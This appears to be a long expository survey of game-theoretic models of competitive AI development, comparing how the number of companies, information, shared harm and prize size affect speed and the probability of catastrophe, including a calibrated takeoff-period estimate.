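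Whether speeds are substitutes or complements depends on how a rival's speed changes an actor's gain from a little more speed of its own. In the worked example, that gain is 2 − X − x, so each unit of a rival's speed lowers it by 1. This effect comes entirely from the squared harm term. If harm were proportional to total speed, cX, an actor's best speed would be 2 − c (within the limits of 0 and 1) whatever its rivals did. Speeds would then be neither substitutes nor complements, and each actor would again have a dominant choice. The contest term doesn't affect the response in this example, because an extra unit of lead is worth the same whether an actor is ahead or behind.

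Speeds can become complements if a catastrophe destroys whatever an actor has. An actor whose rival pulls ahead has less to lose, so it is more willing to take further risk. The worked example doesn't include this effect because its catastrophe does the same harm to a winner and a loser.

In a variation with two actors, one moves at speed x and its rival at speed y. The first actor's business is worth 1 + 2x − y if it survives, and both businesses survive with probability e^(−1.25(x + y)). The actor's best response is 0.3 + y/2, which rises with the rival's speed. In equilibrium, both actors choose a speed of 0.6. Both businesses then survive with a probability of 22 percent, and each actor expects a payoff of 0.36.

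If one actor commits to a speed of 0.2 and its rival sees this, the rival slows from 0.6 to 0.4. The expected payoffs rise to 0.47 for the actor that slowed first and 0.76 for its rival. Slowing first is worthwhile even though the rival gains more. If the rival stayed at 0.6, slowing would not be worthwhile, because the slower actor's payoff would fall to 0.29.

In the original example, an actor that can commit first does best by choosing full speed. Its rival then slows to 0.5, and the payoffs are −0.13 for the first actor and −1.25 for the second. The total speed is 1.5, higher than in the ordinary equilibrium. A public and irreversible commitment can therefore make the race slower or faster, depending on how rivals respond.

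Published models of AI races disagree about how an actor responds to its rivals. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never lowers the proportional gain in profit from a firm's own progress. Firms advance at a fixed speed and choose only when to stop. When the risk is low compared with the profits from further development, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. That preference fits what the company heads say about themselves, but it follows partly from the assumption about profits.

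*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which the response can go either way. Each of N companies chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. One company wins a prize Π for commercial leadership, and arriving early improves the odds of winning. Every company also has a business worth B that does not depend on the prize. A catastrophe at any company destroys the prize and every company's business.

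When one company slows, its rivals become more likely to win. This affects them in two ways:

- With more than two companies, a month's head start now shifts their odds by more, which is a reason to go faster.
- They also have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down.

Gan shows that if the companies start from equal speeds and one slows slightly, its rivals slow when Π/B is above N(N − 2) and speed up when Π/B is below that value.

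| Number of companies | Rivals follow a small slowdown if the prize is more than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (always) |
| 3 | 3 times B |
| 4 | 8 times B |
| 5 | 15 times B |

When two companies are moving at nearly the same speed, their speeds are always complements, so if one slows down, the other does too. With five companies, one slowing down encourages the others to slow down only if the prize is very large. Gan's main scenario has three companies and a prize of exactly three times B, so if one slows down slightly, the others don't change their speed.

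A large slowdown by one company does lead its rivals to slow down. The three companies each start with 50 percent of their computing power in capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one company cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent and the probability falls to 57 percent. If all three cut to 0.06 percent, it would fall to 6 percent. One company's cut therefore achieves 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would, even though its rivals partly follow. Gan built this illustrative scenario from assumed inputs, so the numbers don't describe how actual companies behave.

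There is little direct evidence on how people respond to a rival's speed. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves, as they would if speeds were complements. But the race in that experiment left out the shared harm that makes speeds substitutes in the worked example.

### When a continuous choice becomes all or nothing

Actors may still choose only 0 or 1 even when they can pick any speed in between. If an actor's payoff is linear in its own speed, every increase of the same size changes the payoff by the same amount. The actor therefore goes at full speed if speeding up raises its payoff, and chooses speed 0 if speeding up lowers it. It is indifferent between speeds only when the gains and losses cancel exactly.

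The worked example becomes linear if we remove the actor's own cost and set the harm to cX. Each actor then gains 2 − c per unit of its own speed, but 1 − Nc per unit if all actors speed up equally. Whenever c lies between 1/N and 2, everyone goes at full speed although all would be better off stopping. With two actors and c = 1, both earn 0 if they stop and −1 if they race, while a lone racer earns 1 and leaves its rival with −2. A table with two choices, stopping and full speed, fully describes the actors' decisions in this game.

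An agreed limit at an intermediate speed helps even when no actor would choose that speed for itself. If both actors went at half speed, each would earn −0.5, halfway between what it earns when both race and when both stop. Unlike in the original example, the first reductions in speed are not worth more than the later ones.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can each choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. Speed has no direct cost, and profits and risk depend on the capability a firm has accumulated. At any moment, speed therefore has a linear effect on a firm's future payoff. The strategies Fudenberg and Koh study use only three speeds: zero, full speed and g, the rate at which the safety threshold rises.

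A firm chooses the intermediate speed g when it is exactly at the threshold and further restraint is worthwhile. Going faster would expose it to danger, and going slower would give up safe growth, so it moves with the threshold. Because the firms can change speed at any time, they can also slow down by alternating between racing and pausing.

Intermediate speeds can become attractive again when additional effort brings smaller gains or larger costs. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability, but even this doesn't always make an intermediate speed attractive. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and putting half of a company's computing power into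 research can be an equilibrium.

If the period lasts only 9 months but carries the same overall danger, each month is more dangerous, so getting through it quickly has a safety benefit. In that case, a company whose rivals put half of their computing power into research does better by slowing almost to zero or racing at the maximum than by matching them. Whether actors settle on a moderate speed therefore depends on both how the danger builds up over time and the range of speeds open to them.

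### Cooperation by degrees in biology

Biologists began studying the continuous prisoner's dilemma well before the current debate about AI. In this game, two individuals each decide how much to invest in helping the other. Investing leaves the giver worse off and the recipient better off. If nothing links one individual's investment to the other's, evolution favors investing nothing.

In 1998, Roberts and Sherratt pointed out that when investment is variable, an individual can cheat subtly by investing slightly less than its partner instead of refusing to cooperate, and that many small shortfalls might gradually destroy the relationship. In an AI race, a company could cheat this way by going slightly faster than it agreed to. In the worked example, if two actors agree on a speed of 0.2 and one goes at 0.25, the faster actor's payoff rises from 0.10 to 0.17 and the other's falls to 0.03.

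Roberts and Sherratt proposed a strategy called "raise-the-stakes", which starts with a small investment and increases it if the partner matches it. They found that this strategy could spread in a population where no one cooperated, and that other strategies could not exploit it effectively. A strategy in the two-choice game cannot start small and build up, because the only way to cooperate in that game is to cooperate fully.

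*The continuous prisoner's dilemma and the evolution of cooperation through reciprocal altruism* (Killingback and Doebeli, 2002) studies individuals that base their investment on how well they did in earlier rounds. Those that invest more after profitable encounters can gradually establish cooperation from an uncooperative start and then maintain it.

These results suggest that AI companies could begin with a small mutual slowdown and extend it step by step. But the biological models lack two features of an AI race. In these models, a partner that invests too little in one round gains no lasting lead, whereas an AI company that sped up undetected for a few months might keep its advantage. The models also don't include a shared catastrophe that could end the game while the partners were still building trust.

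Individuals with a continuous range of choices also don't always settle on the same one. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, a later paper on the game also known as chicken, found that small, occasional mutations in the degree of cooperation can gradually split a uniform population into cooperators and cheaters. This doesn't happen in the worked example, because every actor chooses the same speed in its only equilibrium.

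### Investment in patent races

Economists had already treated speed as a continuous choice in their models of patent races, in which firms compete to develop a new technology. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish these models by how much freedom a firm has to adjust its investment:

- Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) gave each firm a single investment choice and related the structure of the market to the intensity and speed of research.
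- Reinganum (1982) let firms commit to a schedule of investment that changes over time. Such a schedule is "open-loop", meaning that a firm does not revise it in response to its rivals' progress.
- Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) let firms observe their rivals' progress and respond to it, as did Fudenberg and three colleagues in 1983. These models examine how firms try to preempt one another, how a follower can leap ahead of the leader, and how firms that fall behind become discouraged.

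The worked example is closest to the models with a single investment choice. The main difference is that research in the patent-race models creates no shared danger. A firm that drops out of such a race loses the prize, but the winner's speed does it no further harm. In the worked example, an actor that withdraws while its rival goes at full speed ends with −1.5. Of that loss, 1 comes from falling behind and 0.5 is its share of the danger its rival creates.

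## Trading safety for speed, and the effect of more competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added a shared danger to the race for a new technology. It appears to contain the first formal model of an AI race with a continuous choice. Each actor chooses how much safety to give up, and the more it gives up, the faster it goes.

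### Capability minus safety

Several actors race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow an actor down, so its score is c − s, and the actor with the highest score wins. An actor with a capability of 1.5 and complete safety scores 0.5, so it loses to one with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.6, which scores 0.6.

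The winner's safety level, s, is also the probability that its AI works as intended. With probability 1 − s, there is a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk.

An actor's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the actors. When e is 0, an actor doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

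Each actor's capability is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Complete safety lowers an actor's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. An actor that drops all its precautions will seldom change the result if µ is 10, but can overturn any lead if µ is 0.5.

### What the actors know

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for three cases, which differ in what the actors know when they choose.

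**Nobody knows any capability, even their own.** This may sound odd, but the report argues that it came close to describing AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All n actors choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one actor lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the gain is ε × es/µ. The cost is ε/n, because an actor's own precautions matter only if it wins. Gain and cost balance at

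s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

**Each actor knows only its own capability.** An actor with capability x chooses

s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. The weakest actors take the greatest risks. A weak actor seldom wins, so it seldom pays for its lack of precautions.

**Everyone knows everyone's capability.** Only the top two actors now matter. Write Δ for the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake, the second actor must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It would then get at most s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses

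s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if its lead is at least e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the probability of disaster is 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.5 and the same lead, it is 40 percent.

Averaging over all possible leads gives the overall probability of disaster when capabilities are public:

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e, and

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

For two actors with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, that is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 42 percent. The table gives the formulas' results for some other cases, all with a µ of 2.

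| Actors | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

### Why knowledge can raise the risk

Knowing the actors' capabilities never reduces the danger in this model. With two actors and an enmity of 1, for example, neither cuts its precautions when capabilities are unknown. When capabilities are public, the lead is less than 1 three times out of four, and the leader then gives up some safety to stay ahead. In the remaining cases the leader is completely safe, as it would have been without the information.

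With five actors, the result is less one-sided. Ignorant actors choose a safety level of 0.4, and a leader that discovers a lead of more than 0.4 becomes more careful. But the average lead is only 0.33, so leaders more often discover a lead below 0.4 and become less careful.

Making capabilities public can raise or lower the probability of disaster, depending on the other parameters. For two actors with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, the probability is 78 percent when each knows only its own capability and 67 percent when all capabilities are public. When capability matters a great deal, public knowledge is more dangerous. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 10, it raises the probability from about 1 percent to about 10 percent. An actor that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak actor wins only if all the others are even weaker. When capabilities are public,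 two very strong actors may still take risks because they are close in capability.

This result concerns what actors know about each other's capability before they choose. It is not an argument against letting rivals check each other's conduct, because actors in this model cannot respond to what the checks reveal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later studied races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that even information about capabilities has two opposing effects on risk.

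### More enmity and more actors

More enmity increases the risk wherever there is any risk, because it makes losing to a rival more painful. Anything that makes losing less painful lowers the risk, including an agreement to share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied such an agreement with the same model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

Adding actors also usually raises the risk, but the reason depends on what the actors know. When n actors are ignorant of capabilities, the loss from lower safety is ε/n, which shrinks as n grows, while the gain stays the same. When capabilities are public, the leader of a larger group tends to be less far ahead of the runner-up. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), which for a µ of 2 falls from 0.67 with two actors to 0.33 with five.

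Armstrong and colleagues found an exception where more competitors reduce the risk of disaster. It occurs when each actor knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ (the importance of capability) of 5, the probability of disaster is 3 percent with two actors and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak actors take risks, and the best of five actors is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

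### Dividing a limited budget

In *Racing to the Precipice*, precautions reduce an actor's speed at a fixed rate, and luck determines the rest. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, and spending on safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls "doom".

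The paper's main result about market structure is that fragmentation, or dividing the same total resources among more firms, shifts resources from safety to speed. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

A small example shows why. Its formulas are invented, and simpler than a serious model would need, but they reproduce the paper's main results:

- N firms divide a pool of resources of size 1 equally. Each puts a share φ of its resources into speed and the rest into safety.
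- The annual rate at which AGI arrives equals the total spent on speed. If every firm's φ is 0.25, the average wait is four years. A firm's chance of being first is its part of the total spent on speed.
- If a firm is first, the probability of catastrophe equals its φ.
- The first firm gains 1 if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe costs every firm 1, whoever caused it. All firms discount the future at 5 percent a year.

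Let U be what the race as a whole is worth to a firm, which may be less than nothing. If the firm gets there first, it gains 1 with probability 1 − φ and loses 1 with probability φ, which averages 1 − 2φ. But arrival also ends the race, so the firm gives up U. How often the firm gets there first is proportional to φ. It therefore chooses φ to make φ(1 − 2φ − U) as large as possible, and the answer is

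φ = (1 − U)/4.

A firm with good prospects spends more on safety because it has more to lose. When the pool has more owners, each has a smaller chance of winning the prize but still suffers the full harm of any catastrophe. This lowers U, which raises φ.

| Firms sharing the pool | Share spent on speed, and probability of catastrophe | Average years until AGI | Average payoff to each firm when AGI arrives |
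|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8.6 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 21% | 4.7 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 28% | 3.6 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 30% | 3.3 | −0.23 |

The last column averages over all the firms that might win, so it includes a firm's losses from other firms' catastrophes as well as from its own.

Under the same formula, the firms' speeds are complements. If one firm commits to more safety, the race becomes more attractive to the others, and they slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to respond the same way in their own model, according to an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

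### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to lose from the arrival of AGI. In smaller markets, firms can expect to gain from it.

In the example, the critical size is three firms. With five, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI than it is in equilibrium, but none gains by leaving the race. A firm that stays has an expected discounted payoff of −0.11. If it left and the other four carried on as before, its expected payoff would fall to −0.23, because it would still suffer any catastrophe but could not win the prize. Dziuda gives the same reason in the Harris School of Public Policy article for why firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

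The loss comes from the pace of the race, not from AGI itself. If all five firms spent 5 percent of their resources on speed instead of 28 percent, each could expect a gain of 0.07. These firms would have reason to support a limit on speed, but not a permanent ban.

The article uses this to explain why some company heads warn about AI in public while investing billions in it. The explanation is coherent, but other beliefs would explain the behavior equally well. An executive may think a catastrophe is quite possible and still expect to gain overall, or may think only rivals' systems are dangerous.

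It is also hard to tell whether the industry is above or below the critical size. If a catastrophe harms each firm by D times the value of the prize, the critical size in the example is 2 + 1/D. That is twelve firms if D is 0.1, four if it is 0.5, and barely more than two if it is 10. With four leading companies, the answer would depend on whether their heads regard a catastrophe as more than half as bad as winning is good. The threshold also changes with the formula. In the worked example with the squared harm term, two actors were enough to leave both with negative payoffs.

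*Racing to the Precipice* can't produce this result, because a disaster is worth 0 and every other outcome is worth at least 0, so no race can have a negative value. It also has no outcome in which nobody builds the AI, so an actor can't compare the race with that alternative.

### More resources for each firm

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. The extra resources also reduce the risk of doom if the number of firms is below the critical market size, but increase it if the number is above.

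The example shows the same pattern when each firm's resources rise from 0.2 to 1.

| Number of firms | Probability of catastrophe, 0.2 each | Probability of catastrophe, 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.4% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.8% | 28.4% |

Extra resources end the race sooner, so firms discount its outcome less, whether good or bad. In a race between two firms, both expect a gain, so U rises, they have more to protect, and φ falls. In a race between five, all expect a loss, so U falls further below zero and φ rises. At the critical number of firms, U is zero however soon AGI arrives, and φ doesn't change.

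In these figures, the number of firms matters far more than their budgets. That may be specific to this example, but the direction of the effect is enough for the paper to question restricting computing power in every kind of market.

### Three assumptions behind these results

Fudenberg and Koh describe the race in *Racing to the Precipice* as static, and say that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add market structure to the same static game. Each actor decides once, so it can't slow down on condition that a rival does, or speed up again as a punishment. This rules out strategies like grim trigger. Armstrong and colleagues do describe teams gradually trimming their precautions in response to each other until they reach the equilibrium, but this is only an interpretation, because they solve for the equilibrium directly. The results therefore apply when cooperation can't develop over time,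 and they probably overstate the danger for actors that watch each other closely and can change course.

Both models also treat the actors as alike in most respects. Capabilities differ in *Racing to the Precipice*, but all the actors have the same enmity and draw their capabilities from the same range. When applying the results to real companies, the number close to the front is a better guide to the danger than the number that say they are building AGI. If capabilities are public, an actor that enters the race behind the second-placed one changes nothing, because the leader's safety depends only on the gap between the top two. A far weaker firm may not even enter. Naudé and Dimitri (2019), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, modelled a winner-takes-all race in which actors must invest in research to compete, and found that only the most competitive teams take part.

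The results depend most on the assumption that a disaster harms everyone equally. Bova and colleagues point out that *Racing to the Precipice* makes this assumption by giving every actor a payoff of 0 after a disaster, and they suggest that it could also fit a lesser disaster that led to a complete ban on the technology.

Suppose instead that the loser gets 1 − e whether or not the winner's AI fails. When capabilities are public, the leader could then choose a safety level of Δ + 1 − e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety would be 0.7 instead of 0.4. Shared harm makes the second actor more willing to take risks, because staying behind doesn't protect it from the leader's mistakes.

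Racing at a loss depends on the same assumption. If a catastrophe hurt only the firm that caused it, a firm could guarantee itself a payoff of zero by leaving the race, so no firm would stay in with a negative expected payoff.

### Are two competitors the worst case?

Polborn (2025), a co-author of the joint paper, had reached a different conclusion a year before it appeared. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* found that the danger is greatest with two competitors and declines as more join.

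In this model, each actor decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any actor reaches a critical level, which none of them knows, a catastrophe strikes them all. Otherwise the actors compete for a prize, and an actor with strength x wins with a probability proportional to x to the power α. A larger α makes a small advantage more decisive. At an α of 30, an actor 10 percent stronger than its only rival is favored to win by 17 to 1.

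In equilibrium, every actor chooses the same level of restriction. An actor that is stricter than the most reckless one will loosen its restrictions to match, because doing so adds no danger. For the same reason, maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium. The comparison between groups of different sizes uses the safest equilibrium for each size.

The next table uses an example from Polborn in which risk rises in proportion to looseness and a catastrophe does ten times as much harm as the prize is worth.

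| Number of actors | Probability of catastrophe, α = 3 | Probability of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

These figures follow from the paper's full condition for an equilibrium, which requires that no actor can gain by jumping ahead, however far. The paper's curves use a simpler formula that rules out gains only from small increases. For ten actors, this formula gives 2.6 and 21 percent, but at those levels an actor could gain from a larger jump. The decline still occurs in this example, but it is less steep than the paper suggests, especially when a small advantage is decisive.

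The disagreement arises from different assumptions about whose recklessness causes the catastrophe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's does. If one of ten actors cuts its precautions, it will probably lose anyway, and the cut will then do no harm, so cutting adds little risk. The example with the shared pool works the same way. In Polborn's model, the most reckless actor endangers everyone whether it wins or not. An actor that goes further than the others risks a full share of the catastrophe, however large the group, while the benefit shrinks because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. Polborn's result also requires that the prize be worth no more to any actor than avoiding the catastrophe.

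Which assumption fits AI depends on what the danger is. The 2025 model fits better if the danger comes from a property that all sufficiently advanced systems share. Its opening example is the worry among Manhattan Project physicists that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If one country's bomb could have done so, another country's bomb of the same power could have too. The other two models fit better if the danger depends on how carefully the first AGI was built. A third possibility is that each company's system carries a separate risk, so that a newcomer adds danger even if no other company changes its behavior. Gan finds that in this case the total risk rises with the number of companies, even where each puts less of its computing power into research.

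*Racing to the Precipice* and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* agree that more competitors generally mean more danger, with one exception involving private knowledge of capability. The 2025 model agrees with them that going from one developer to two increases the danger. A lone actor in *Racing to the Precipice* would choose complete safety because it has nobody to beat, and Polborn also finds that a single developer would be more careful than competing ones. In the example with the shared pool, splitting one firm into two raises the probability of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points, and going from five firms to ten raises it by 2 points.

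## How much of the speed comes from competition: a calibrated estimate

The formulas in the last section show the direction of competition's effect, but their units aren't calibrated to months or to the budgets of actual companies. Gan tries to estimate the effect in months and probabilities for the "takeoff period", the stretch between automated machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists. In the main scenario, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of a catastrophe such as losing control of their AI. If the same companies all followed the common rule that would be best for them, the period would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

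### From computing power to danger

Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Its capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. If the company has computing power K and puts a share x of it into capability research, F grows at the rate

φ(F) × √(xK).

The factor φ(F) measures how much AI helps with its own improvement, and it rises tenfold over the period. K doubles every six months, whatever the companies do. Both speed up progress, so a company at full speed needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and 3 months for the second.

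Because computing power keeps growing, a large cut in research causes a fairly modest delay. In the main scenario, the number of months T that the period takes follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

A research share of 50 percent gives a period of 18 months, and a share of 25 percent gives 22 months. The common rule sets the share at only 0.06 percent, about 800 times smaller than 50 percent. The period is then 69 months, less than four times as long as 18 months, because by the end of it each company has almost 2,900 times its original computing power. This result depends on chips and data centres continuing to double every six months for nearly six years.

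Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous. Gan fixes each company's safety research at 5 percent of its computing power, which adds 0.086 to S every month. The hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S),

where the pace is the rate at which F is growing. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by 0.36.

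The first term in the brackets, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It accumulates each month the model stays in use. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It accumulates with every gain in capability, however long that gain takes. The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

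Slowing down adds months of exposure to the state hazard but doesn't change the number of steps. It makes a catastrophe less likely only if safety knowledge grows fast enough in the meantime. In this model, if safety research achieved nothing, the racing companies would not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of 1.39.

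### What a month of delay is worth

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. For companies that put half their computing power into research, a month's delay lowers H by 0.108 because safety knowledge grows, and raises it by 0.026 because exposure lasts longer. V is therefore about 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. One month of delay would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

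In the main scenario, V falls as companies slow down, so they slow until V no longer exceeds the hurdle, Gan's term for what another month costs them.

If a common rule delays every company by a month, their chances of winning the prize don't change, and the only loss is that everyone's payoff arrives a month later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the expected payoff by more than 0.25 percent.

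A company that slows down alone faces a much higher hurdle. Suppose one of the three companies delays its arrival by a month:

- It lowers total hazard by only V/3, because its own systems account for a third of the total.
- It loses 0.25 percent of its payoff to discounting.
- Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. The prize is worth 3B and the company has a separate business worth B, so it expects 2B in all and loses 2.5 percent of that.

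The delay is worthwhile only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least 8.25 percent. For N companies, the condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the main scenario, π is one half. The parameter κ measures how much a head start matters. Each month's lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, so with the scenario's κ of 0.075, a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. A company that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together then has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize.

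### Dividing the blame

The contest for the prize and the hazard externality both raise a racing company's hurdle above the common rule's. The externality arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. Gan removes these forces one at a time, either by awarding the prize by lottery or by making each company count all the hazard from its own research.

| Forces at work | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
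|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (racing) | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from racing to the common rule lowers the probability by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points (91 percent) if it is done before removing the externality, but only 27 points (39 percent) if it is done afterwards. The average over the two orders is 65 percent.

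The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the hazard it causes will accept three times as much hazard for any given private gain, including a better chance at the prize. In the table, the externality alone adds 0.5 percentage points to the common rule's hurdle and the contest alone adds 2.5, but together they add 8. The other 5 points exist only when both forces are present, so they count toward the effect of whichever force is removed first.

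The 91 percent is therefore the effect of ending the contest if companies continued to ignore the harm they cause each other. If liability rules, for example, already made each company bear that harm, the added effect of ending the contest would be 39 percent.

The race would slow even if the contest only weakened. If κ were half as large, perhaps because customers switched easily to a later, better model, the companies would put 8 percent of their computing power into research. The takeoff period would last 29 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

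### More companies

The effect of adding companies depends on whether each newcomer adds hazard of its own. Gan's main assumption is that it doesn't. If all companies choose the same research share, total hazard is the same for any number of companies, and each is responsible for an equal part. The alternative assumption is that each company adds as much hazard as one of the original three. In both cases a newcomer brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool.

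| Number of companies | Hurdle, same total hazard | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe | Hurdle, each adds hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 7.5% |

The research shares, periods and probabilities in the table are for the main assumption. Under it, each newcomer raises the hurdle, both by lowering the part of the hazard that a company counts as its own and by adding a rival to take the prize from. With four or five companies, research takes everything except the 5 percent for safety, so nobody serves any customers. The model allows this because it leaves out the revenue companies earn from customers along the way.

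If each company adds its own hazard, the hurdle peaks at three companies. With more than three, each company's chance of winning is so small that improving it slightly is worth less relative to the business the company already has. The total hazard still rises with the number of companies. Two companies and five have the same hurdle of 7.5 percent and choose the same research share, but five create two and a half times as much hazard. Gan checked this only for one to five companies in the scenario, so it is a numerical result, not a general theorem.

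### Where the inputs come from

Several of the inputs come from an example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group said it was "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI pursue its developers' goals, and it offered the numbers only "for the sake of example".

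| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Number of companies | 3 | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability after a 12-month pause | 40% | AI Futures Project's figure for another policy |
| Research share of racing companies | 50% | Gan's assumption |
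| Prize's share of industry value | 50% | Gan's assumption |
| State hazard's share of the total at full speed | 50% | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of safety knowledge | 0.086 a month | Gan's fit to the 40 percent |
| Sensitivity of the contest, κ | 0.075 a month | Gan's fit to the 50 percent research share |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are therefore starting points, not predictions. The model's results are the figures for the common rule and for races with one of the two forces removed.

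The value of delay depends on how fast safety knowledge grows, but the estimate of that growth is weakly supported. In the AI Futures Project's example, a 40 percent risk would remain if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan applies the same figure to a different policy, a 12-month halt to capability research at the start of the period, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the halt to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan acknowledges in the companion paper that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

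If safety knowledge grew a quarter more slowly, with everything else as before, racing companies would put 95 percent of their computing power into research and the probability of catastrophe would be 89 percent. If safety knowledge grew a quarter faster, the probability would fall from 75 to 63 percent with the research share held at 50 percent, but the companies would raise the share to 61 percent, bringing the probability back up to 66 percent.

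Gan calculates the strength of the contest, κ, as a residual. Gan starts from companies that put half of their computing power into research, finds that discounting and the hazard externality can't explain so high a share when a month's delay is worth 8.3 percent, and sets κ high enough to make up the difference. κ therefore also includes anything else that makes companies hurry, such as pressure from investors or an executive's belief that the danger is small.

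### If the danger is smaller

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave that probability in 2022 for misaligned AI taking over by 2100. Racing companies again choose a research share of 50 percent, because the model is fitted to produce that share.

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period under the common rule | 69 months | 48 months |
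| Probability of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
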